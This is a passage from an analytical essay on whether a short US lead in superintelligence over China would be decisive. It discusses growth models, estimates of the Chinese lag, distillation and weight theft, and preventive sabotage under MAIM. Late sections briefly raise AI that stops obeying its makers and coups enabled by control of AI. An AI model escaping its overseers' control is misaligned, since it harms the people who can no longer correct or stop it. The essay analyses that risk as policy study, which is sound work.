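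Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. This removes the most familiar limit on growth, the supply of workers, because a bloc can run more AI instead. In an appendix, he treats AI as an imperfect substitute and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible.

How far a short lead can become economic dominance depends on how well AI can substitute for people. Suppose human and AI work are complementary enough that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.5. If AI already contributes as much work as people do, his formula implies that no number of additional AI workers could more than double the effective workforce. However long its lead, a leader could then never have more than twice the effective workforce of a follower whose AI already contributes that much.

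Such a low figure is hard to reconcile with superintelligence and capable robots, which would leave few jobs that only people could do. But it could fairly describe the first few years, when AI would do the thinking and people would still do most of the physical work. If the lead is short, those are the years when only the leader would have superintelligence.

Sytsma reports that a semiconductor factory takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, and a data centre 15 months to five and a half years. Suppose again that the United States gets superintelligence in January 2030 and China in January 2032. A chip factory that American companies started on the first day would not open until the middle of 2032 at the earliest, unless superintelligence sped up construction.

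Sytsma answers that slow investment delays a runaway gap but does not prevent it. In his runs with slow investment, the leader still became 100 times as rich in 39 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the length of its head start. This is a good answer if the gap keeps reinforcing itself for decades, but a poor one if the leader has to gain a lasting advantage within two years.

He also assumes that AI stays under human control and does what its owners want, and he leaves out alliances and ordinary trade.

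### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that the leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone, though he calls his conclusions tentative.

Most economies today grow at a fairly steady rate, so their relative sizes change slowly. Davidson expects growth to keep accelerating once economies can build their own workers. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts 25 per cent larger than another, and the larger initially grows by 5 per cent a year and the smaller by 4 per cent. The larger economy is 1.5 times as big as the smaller after ten years, twice as big after 15 and six times as big after 19.

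The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being true before then. Davidson's argument only requires output to double every couple of years or faster for long enough, and he thinks it might double in weeks with the best possible technology.

Trade makes this much harder for a single country. If all the other countries trade with each other, they form one large economy, and the leader can outgrow them only if it produces more than half of the world's output. The United States produces about a quarter, so its output would first have to triple relative to everyone else's. If it grew by 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world by 3 per cent, that would take nearly five years. If American output doubled every year from the start, it would take about 20 months, and a two-year lead would be just long enough.

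Davidson considers a rise above half of world output quite plausible. He says that Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and calculates that a similar gain would give the United States about 70 per cent. But the usual historical estimates show Britain's share only about tripling between 1700 and 1870, to roughly 9 per cent. The rise is eightfold only if one starts counting in about 1500. Britain was also ahead of its rivals for decades, so its history is weak evidence about a lead of two years.

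The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they wouldn't need a lead to pass that threshold. But they would need to stop trading with the rest of the world on terms that let it keep up. This would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips require machines and materials from many places. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but argues that an economy doubling every year would soon make up the loss. He adds that the leading bloc could separate gradually or use the threat of a break to get better terms.

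He finds it harder to answer the objection that rivals can copy the leader's technology. In the twentieth century Japan and later China grew faster than the United States because they could adopt technology others had already developed. A company that sells access to its AI lets foreigners train their own systems on its answers, and a buyer can take a robot apart to copy its design.

Even without copying, much of the new industry might be built abroad. An American superintelligence would be most useful where there were factories and workers to carry out its plans, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Davidson gives the example of an American AI telling German workers how to build better robots with the machines they already have. If several American companies competed to sell this advice, German companies might keep most of the profit. The robots, and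 any robots they built, would also be in Germany. The US government could forbid such sales, but American companies would then lose a lot of revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors.

One reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* commented online that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI did the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and a foreign government could not place a human spy in a company staffed by AI. The reader thought even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it was years, or perhaps months, ahead and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

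This is a fair point about research, but it does not apply to products that the country sells. The leader's advantage also depends on how quickly AI improves after the intelligence explosion. If progress slows, a follower could have nearly equal AI within a year or two, while most of the robots and factories of an industrial explosion were still unbuilt. The leader's early advantage would then be small compared with the growth still to come. If AI kept improving quickly for many years, the follower would stay far behind.

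Davidson calculates how fast a single company's capital would have to grow for a lead of months to bring economic dominance. He supposes that the company has a monopoly on the best AI and buys $1 trillion worth of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the monopoly lasted another nine months, the company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's. Davidson originally expected the first doublings to take about a year each and thought the company would probably fail to overtake. He later added that its success looked more plausible if it had already been through an intelligence explosion.

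A leader might also make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming resources in space. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that captured most of the rest would dwarf every economy on Earth. Davidson isn't sure that the leader's share of space resources would be larger than its existing share of the world economy. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, which would preserve its advantage without increasing it.

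He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He considers this most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Besides an early lead, such a plan would require years of discipline from many governments and companies.

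### The country that uses AI best

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that being first matters so much. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Such technologies, like electricity, have uses in almost every industry. In a December 2025 interview in Good Authority, *Who will win the AI race?*, he applied the theory to AI and argued that the race depends less on innovation than on implementation.

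His historical cases include Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the more productive economy, partly because it had many ordinary engineers who could bring new machine tools into one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but it never overtook the United States, where companies found more uses for computers.

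If AI spreads as slowly as these technologies did, a lead of two years hardly matters. Suppose the United States gets superintelligence in 2030 and takes 15 years to put it to work in half of its companies, while China gets it in 2032 but needs only ten years. China would then have it working in half of its companies by 2042, three years before the United States.

But China might not be the faster of the two. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises a 2023 paper in which Ding found that China is much worse at spreading technology than people usually assume. If he is right, slow diffusion would help preserve an American lead.

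Ding claims less for the theory than some of his readers do. He told ECIPE (2025), a European economic policy institute, that he was asking how new technology made Britain the most productive economy, if technology was the main cause. He said he was not trying to explain everything about Britain's rise to power.

The theory also relies on a shortage of trained people, which superintelligence might remove. In the past, new technology spread slowly partly because it took years to train enough people to use it. A superintelligence could plan the changes to a factory itself and explain them to every worker, but it could not supply the power, replace the old machines overnight or make a government change its laws. AI would therefore probably spread much faster than electricity did, but some countries would still adopt it faster than others.

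Sytsma's model includes deployment, but in every run the leader begins level or ahead in technology, deployment and hardware. He doesn't test the case that interests Ding most, in which the follower is ahead in deployment. The flywheel equations give a very different result if the leader starts 0.1 ahead in technology and the follower starts 0.2 ahead in deployment. With plentiful hardware, the follower learns so much from using AI more widely that it takes the lead in technology after about seven months. The same feedback then keeps widening its lead. Strong feedback can therefore help the country that uses AI most, even if another country had the better AI first.

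Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos laboratory, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues about useful products. Fitch thought a country that quietly used AI to put fusion power on the grid or develop a $500 electric car "can own the economy of the world".

### When wealth becomes military power

A richer country can afford a larger military, but a poorer one can compensate by spending a larger share of its income. During the Cold War, the Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of America's, and the Soviet Union kept up by spending about 15 per cent of its output on defence when the United States spent 5 or 6 per cent. If a leader spends 3 per cent of its income on its military, the share a follower must spend to match it is as follows.

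| Leader's income relative to follower's | Share of its income the follower must spend |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 5% |
| 4 times | 12% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 300% |

If a two-year lead made the leader 1.6 times as rich as the follower, the follower could easily match its military spending. It could match a leader four times as rich with some hardship. Matching one ten times as rich would require the sacrifices countries make in a major war, and matching one a hundred times as rich would be impossible. Even with equal spending, the leader might be stronger because it had better weapons. A country with lower manufacturing costs would also get more drones for the same money.

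Turning wealth into weapons also takes time. James Fearon suggests, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that the country that gains most militarily from AI may be the one that uses it to make its arms industry radically more efficient. He thinks this would depend more on a country's government and society than on its AI, because somebody has to settle conflicts between companies, officials and armed services.

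Similarly, a country could have far more AI chips than its rival and still be slow to use them in a crisis if they belonged to hundreds of companies. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a government would take to get the country's computers running for national purposes after deciding to do so. No country publishes this figure.

A much richer country could eventually defeat a rival without nuclear weapons by outproducing it. But Fearon argues that even enormous wealth would not make it safe to invade a nuclear state, unless the invader had also paid for a way to disarm it.

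Fearon accepts that better conventional forces would still matter in smaller disputes. He mentions Azerbaijan, which used drones to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory Armenia had supported but did not consider worth risking its own survival for. A rich leader might win many contests of this kind, even against nuclear powers. But like Weisiger, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers.

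Economic dominance could also bring influence without war. A country that made most of the world's medicines, robots and computer chips could reward friendly countries with them and withhold them from hostile ones. If it became 100 times as rich as China, other governments would have strong reasons to side with it in disputes over trade or the South China Sea. China could still refuse to surrender, but it would have little to offer its supporters.

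## How long a lead would last

The value of a six-month lead can change quickly during an intelligence explosion.

Suppose the leader takes 12 months to build the first generation of AI designed by AI, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Progress stops after the sixth generation. The follower works at the same speed but starts six months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's generation | Follower's generation | Generations ahead |
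|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 24 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 27 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The leader stays six months ahead throughout, but its advantage grows from one generation to a peak of five just before month 24, and then disappears. The leader is at least three generations ahead for six months, from month 22.5 to month 28.5. If both countries move at the same speed, an intelligence explosion makes a lead more valuable but does not make it last longer.

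Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lead is about five points. If progress were ten times as fast, it would be about 47 points, compared with 26 for the whole advance from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

### The American lead in late 2026

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and rated models on a scale that accounts for the difficulty of each task. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5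 has about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

Many of the estimates concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September, Mozilla estimated that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

| Source | Period | Models compared | Months behind |
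|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and American | 7 (average) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and best American | 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed | 4 (average) |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Chinese open-weight and best American | 4 |

The gap may be growing again. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months, as export controls and a crackdown on copying put pressure on Chinese companies.

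A follower can get closer in time without getting closer in ability. In early 2026, when open-weight models were four months behind, Epoch AI measured an average gap of eight points. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

Percentage differences in test scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look small, because strong models all score close to 100 per cent on the easier tests. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 per cent. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on one mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a programming test that CAISI had kept private,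 they scored 44 and 78.

The gap also depends on the skill. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in one set of web-design coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It ranked third on one independent index, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01. It was much worse at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in an average of 20. It completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack with 32 steps, once in ten attempts. An American model had first done so in April, so by that measure China was only three months behind, but the best American models succeeded six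 or seven times out of ten.

Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (4 December 2026), the model had matched an American closed model within 93 days but was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on a separate index.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test, but an intelligence explosion would depend on the models companies use internally. American companies have stronger models they have not released, so the true lead may be longer. It may also be shorter, because Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves, according to Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026).

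If the American lead is about four to nine months, it is shorter than the one to three years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. Even if research ran ten times faster, that lead would amount to only three to eight years of progress in military technology. Of his three claims, only the one about "mere months" fits a lead this short.

The difference in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis in which China's Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as America's Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese companies also use American chips, so the gap is smaller than that. Another study it cites estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry if Washington tightened its controls. Anthropic was arguing for tighter controls, so it had a reason to choose striking figures.

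### How a follower catches up

The fastest way to catch up would be to steal the leader's model. A thief with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be behind only by the time it took to get the copy running. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a scale of five security levels, only the highest of which can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They doubt that quick fixes could raise AI companies, which are generally thought to be at level two or three, to level four or five within a few months.

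The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, so a company can watch for unusually large transfers. A training method is harder to protect because an employee can remember it. But stolen models would go out of date quickly during an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a copy stolen a month ago would be as outdated as a ten-month-old model is now. To keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing models or have enough computing power to improve them without further theft.

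A follower can also train its own model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that Chinese companies have used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted this way. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the methods were becoming more sophisticated (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

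Distillation works only on abilities that the leader lets outsiders use. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping hackers, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3 did so badly at hacking. A leader in an intelligence explosion could stop distillation by keeping its best models private, though it would lose the revenue from selling them.

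Chinese companies get access to American chips by smuggling them or by renting computers abroad. Anthropic notes that prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in South-East Asian data centres. American export law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, and a bill to change this had passed the House but not the Senate by May.

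Losing access to overseas computers would slow Chinese companies considerably. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it is cut off entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the longer interval halved its rate of progress, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year.

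Followers also make discoveries themselves, and they know what to look for once another company has shown that it is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It kept the method secret, but DeepSeek released a similar model four months later and published its own method. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the discovery may not have been entirely independent.

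Open-weight releases spread such advances further, because companies anywhere can build on them. The House Homeland Security Committee calls this a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and found that American companies already use Chinese models widely. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of having the best models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative. Open-weight releases affect the length of a lead mainly by bringing other countries almost as close to the leader as China is.

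### The forecast of 2024

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that China could "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought electricity and construction would limit the largest computing clusters more than chips would. In a decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the entire United States had, and he judged Huawei's chips to be only two to three times worse value for money than Nvidia's.

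China has not outbuilt the United States in computing power, mainly because it cannot make enough chips. Aschenbrenner called the number of chips China could make a "critical open question", but thought it had a reasonable chance of producing them at large scale within a few years. According to Anthropic, leading Chinese companies now say a shortage of computing power is one of their main constraints.

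He was closer to the truth about algorithms. In 2024 he thought Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies, and they are now within months of the best models. But Anthropic, which has an incentive to mention theft, attributes their progress to talent, evasion of the chip controls and distillation, and does not mention stolen weights.

His forecast also assumed that the Chinese government would make an all-out effort to build AGI, which it may not have done yet. *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities but is not the overriding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

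### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of a lead in AI may matter more than being first. They think that people who want to race to AGI often picture a threshold instead, a level of AI that gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone who has not reached it. But if AI progresses through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A country with superintelligence might therefore be able to crush a rival that had today's AI, but not one whose AI was only slightly worse than its own.

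This is a good objection to comparing a superintelligent military with today's. In the example at the start of this section, the leader's sixth-generation AI briefly faces a rival's first-generation AI, and six months later both sides have sixth-generation AI. A slightly weaker AI could still find most of the flaws in its own country's software and design decoys for its missiles.

A large lead may be hard to build. Brundage and Werner point out that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns. If so, the leader has to work harder for each further step while the follower copies steps already taken.

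An intelligence explosion could widen a short lead, because the leader's better AI would find improvements faster than the follower could copy them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that large leads could follow if each improvement in algorithms made the next one easier to find. Their main answer is that an explosion also makes it more likely that people lose control of their AI, in which case no country has the advantage. This is a serious reason not to race, but a leader that did keep control could still be far ahead.

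### When a small lead grows

Whether the lead itself grows, rather than just the difference in ability, depends on how quickly each country gets through the explosion:

lead at the end = lead at the start + follower's time − leader's time.

Suppose the leader starts six months ahead and takes a year to reach superintelligence. If the follower also takes a year, the lead stays at six months, but it disappears if the leader pauses for six months to make its AI safe. If the follower takes two years because it has fewer chips, and the leader doesn't pause, the lead grows to 18 months. Aschenbrenner himself worries that China could steal an automated researcher and then overtake the United States by being less cautious.

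The advantage in computing power is therefore the best reason to think that a small American lead could grow. A country with 11 times as much computing power could run 11 times as many AI researchers and experiments. It would not necessarily progress 11 times as fast, since ideas get harder to find, but a follower progressing even half as fast as the leader would fall far behind. The growth of the lead depends on keeping the follower from getting the leader's chips and model weights. Even then, the follower could start to catch up once the leader's progress slowed.

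### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In its first scenario, they stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese use of foreign data centres and curb distillation. When American companies release a major advance in 2028, China gets nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Other countries then want to partner with the United States, which extends its lead and gives it leverage over China.

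In the second scenario, governments don't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gains the advantage by adopting slightly worse AI faster in its economy and military, while selling cheap models and data centres abroad. Anthropic therefore accepts that a country could have the best models and still lose, although it considers model quality the most important part of the competition.

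Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It sells closed models in competition with Chinese companies. Axios reported that Kimi K3 cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in one comparison. The paper may still be right, but its most optimistic claim, that the right policies could at least double the lead in about two years, needs better support than one company's scenario. Even a doubled lead would only reach the lower part of Aschenbrenner's range.

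Jeffrey Ding replied about two weeks later with *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter, ChinAI. He calls seven of the paper's assumptions unfounded. One is that AI will transform everything by 2028, and he points out that in January 2025 Amodei had expected such AI in 2026 or 2027. Another is that a military can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding expects AI to spread slowly, and notes that OpenAI engineers who had AI write all the code for a product for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes.

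Ding also doubts that China would win if the two countries' models were about equally good. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian companies and the military. He rejects the choice between two scenarios, partly because the two countries' AI industries are entangled. The American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

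His strongest objection is to having only two scenarios. The lead could easily be nine months in 2028, or the United States could be ahead in hacking and level in everything else. He is less convincing when he lists Chinese dependence on distillation among the unfounded assumptions, because his footnote mainly complains about Anthropic's broad language and its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The November findings from Congress and Reuters have since strengthened Anthropic's case.

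One reader replied that Ding hardly considers the possibility of AI improving itself very quickly. This matters most for export controls, which Ding warns may push China to build its own advanced chip industry. That would shorten the American lead in the long run, which is a strong argument against the controls if superintelligence is ten or more years away. But if it is two years away, China has little time to build the factories, and the controls probably lengthen the lead when it matters most.

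### What could raise or lower each country's power

CNAS assumes that AGI is coming and concludes that building it would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The country that built it would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always succeed.

AGI could make a country more powerful through faster economic growth, new military capabilities and greater influence over the world's information. It could also weaken the country if the government lost control of the AI or if the political effects were damaging. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion AGI's impact on society so that cohesion does not break down at home or abroad. A country could reach AGI first and end up weaker than before, for instance if mass unemployment brought down its government while its rival was still preparing.

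CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. The lead lasts as long as the third phase. In case China gets AGI first, CNAS wants the United States to prepare to shorten that phase by reverse-engineering or stealing China's AGI. Aschenbrenner feared China would do the same to the United States.

The phases might also be hard to tell apart, because AGI may arrive gradually or in secret. The leader might then waste months of its lead before realising it had one, and the follower might not know how far behind it was.

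## Preventive attack, sabotage and loss of control

A country that expects to be at its rival's mercy in two years has a reason to attack now, while it still can. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war. The more decisive a lead in superintelligence looks, the stronger that reason becomes. If Chinese leaders believed Aschenbrenner's claims about American dominance, they might try to stop the United States from achieving it.

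In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner writes that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", because, as his footnote about disabling enemy clusters explains, there will be only a limited window before somebody pulls ahead for good. He adds that AGI might arrive in about 2027, just when many observers expect China to be ready to invade Taiwan, and he thinks the race could end in the middle of a world war. Yet he leaves the risk of attack out when he estimates what a lead is worth.

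The time needed to field new weapons lengthens the window for a preventive attack. If the United States builds superintelligence in January 2030 and its first new weapons enter service in 2034, China has four years to attack the data centres before those weapons can protect them.

### When attacking looks better than waiting

Pruet and colleagues consider two countries. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or sign an agreement that keeps the two roughly level. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If the benefits of AI grow gradually, the country that is behind loses by attacking and can tolerate the harm from waiting. If the benefits arrive abruptly and soon become decisive, waiting may harm it more than attacking would. A country that believes it has time to respond is therefore less likely to strike.

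Suppose the Chinese government counts American domination as a loss of 100 and nuclear war as a loss of 200. It can wait, secretly sabotage the American project, or bomb the data centres. Sabotage has a 30 per cent chance of stopping the project, with a 1 per cent chance of causing nuclear war and otherwise a loss of 5 from retaliation. Bombing has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project, with a 10 per cent chance of causing nuclear war and otherwise a loss of 10 from retaliation. If an attack fails, China is as likely to end up dominated as if it had waited.

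Let p be the chance of domination if China waits, w the chance that an attack causes nuclear war, r the loss from lesser retaliation and f the chance that the attack fails. Then

expected loss from waiting = 100p

expected loss from attacking = 200w + (1 − w) × (r + 100p × f)

| Chance of domination (p) | Waiting | Sabotage | Bombing | Smallest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14 | 33 | Waiting |
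| 20% | 20 | 21 | 36 | Waiting |
| 40% | 40 | 35 | 43 | Sabotage |
| 60% | 60 | 49 | 51 | Sabotage |
| 80% | 80 | 62 | 58 | Bombing |

Waiting is best when p is below about 23 per cent, sabotage is best from there to about 66 per cent, and bombing is best above that. I chose the inputs for illustration, and the result is sensitive to them. For example, if bombing had a 20 per cent chance of causing nuclear war, it would never be the best choice.

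Fear of an uncontrolled AI adds to p. If China saw a 10 per cent chance of the Americans losing control of their AI, considered that as bad as domination, and saw a 15 per cent chance of domination if the Americans kept control, the total would be 23.5 per cent, just enough to make sabotage look better than waiting.

Anything that weakens Aschenbrenner's claim lowers p. If Chinese missiles could survive a disarming strike, and China would have its own superintelligence within two years, China could reasonably wait. If a lead would bring complete dominance, p is close to 100 per cent and waiting is the worst of the three options. China is therefore most likely to attack if Aschenbrenner's claim is true and China knows it.

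China would act on its own estimate of p, which could be wrong. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Chinese officials with the same belief might well react the same way.

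### Whether a government would really attack

Countries that have attacked a rival's weapons programme have usually chosen rivals without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Officials who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and a cyberattack might not stop the research. But a government might accept some risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did in the Cuban Missile Crisis, especially if its rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

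To attack or sabotage the leader's project, the follower would need time to notice the leader's progress and respond. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS, an AI policy think tank, expects that an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would probably give China that time. A sudden jump from a large algorithmic breakthrough might catch China off guard, but IAPS would find this surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

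Governments could also go to war because they misjudge each other's strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could both believe they were likely to win. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing the other had hacked its forces. Taiwan adds another danger. It makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so China could slow the American project by blockading the island, without firing at the United States itself.

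### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Expecting this should deter every state from trying. They believe the AI superpowers are already in this position because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

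A state would begin by spying on the project, and might then use hackers or insiders to sabotage the AI's training. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks that disable cooling systems or power plants, then to bombing data centres, and finally to threatening targets unrelated to AI.

A leader might try to protect its data centres by building them underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build, would cost far more and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. This is a good objection when the lead is short, because several extra years of construction would use up the lead.

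Spreading the work across many ordinary data centres would be quicker. If the United States had 11 times China's computing power, as one estimate in the last section suggested it might, it could lose half and still have more than five times as much. It could also keep copies of a finished model in many places. Bombing would then achieve little, but a hacker who corrupted the shared training code could still damage the project at every site.

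Rivals also have to know when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of MAIM, objects that intelligence about AI projects is unreliable and that no clear threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what its computers are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, carried out partly by AI so that the inspected country reveals fewer secrets. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM, assumes that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. They probably are, but they would still need up-to-date knowledge of what a particular laboratory had achieved.

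The most serious objection to threatening sabotage is the risk of escalation. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues call the threat "unilateral and coercive". An article in AI Frontiers argues in response that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence. It acknowledges that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation, but predicts that norms will adapt. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

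A Chinese government might sincerely believe it was attacking in self-defence. But the conflict would stay small only if the Americans agreed, and a president probably would not agree just after the country's most valuable data centres had been destroyed.

Another difference from nuclear deterrence makes MAIM less stable. A country with missile submarines can wait until its enemy attacks and still retaliate, but a country that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes. Its chances may also fall as the rival's AI gets better at defending computers, so it has a reason to act early, when the evidence is poorest.

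### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this tension to argue against racing. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They argue that these same assumptions, which make a race attractive, also make it extremely dangerous.

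The first danger they describe is war. A well-informed rival would see the American project as a threat to its survival. A rival would refrain from attacking only if it did not understand the threat, if the United States could hide its progress, or if it expected to win the race itself. The first case contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. The United States is unlikely to be able to hide a project that needs huge data centres. A rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the United States no time to be careful.

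Better security does not solve this problem, because a rival that can no longer keep pace by stealing the research has more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman add that a war game about AI races regularly ended with the countries that were behind starting a military conflict. This is weak evidence, since players do not have to live with the consequences.

Katzke and Futerman also expect the race to make loss of control worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal danger to its makers if it stopped obeying them. To give one country a decisive lead, it would also have to improve extremely fast, because other countries could keep up with slow progress. That speed would leave little time to work out how to control it.

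Even an obedient AI could endanger the country that built it, because it would obey very few people. The company, project leader or security officials in charge would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, and could use it to stage a coup. If the United States won the race, such a coup could end its democracy.

From these dangers, Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate it with these payoffs for one country:

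| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, about 11 per cent. Inspections would not have to be very reliable to create that much trust.

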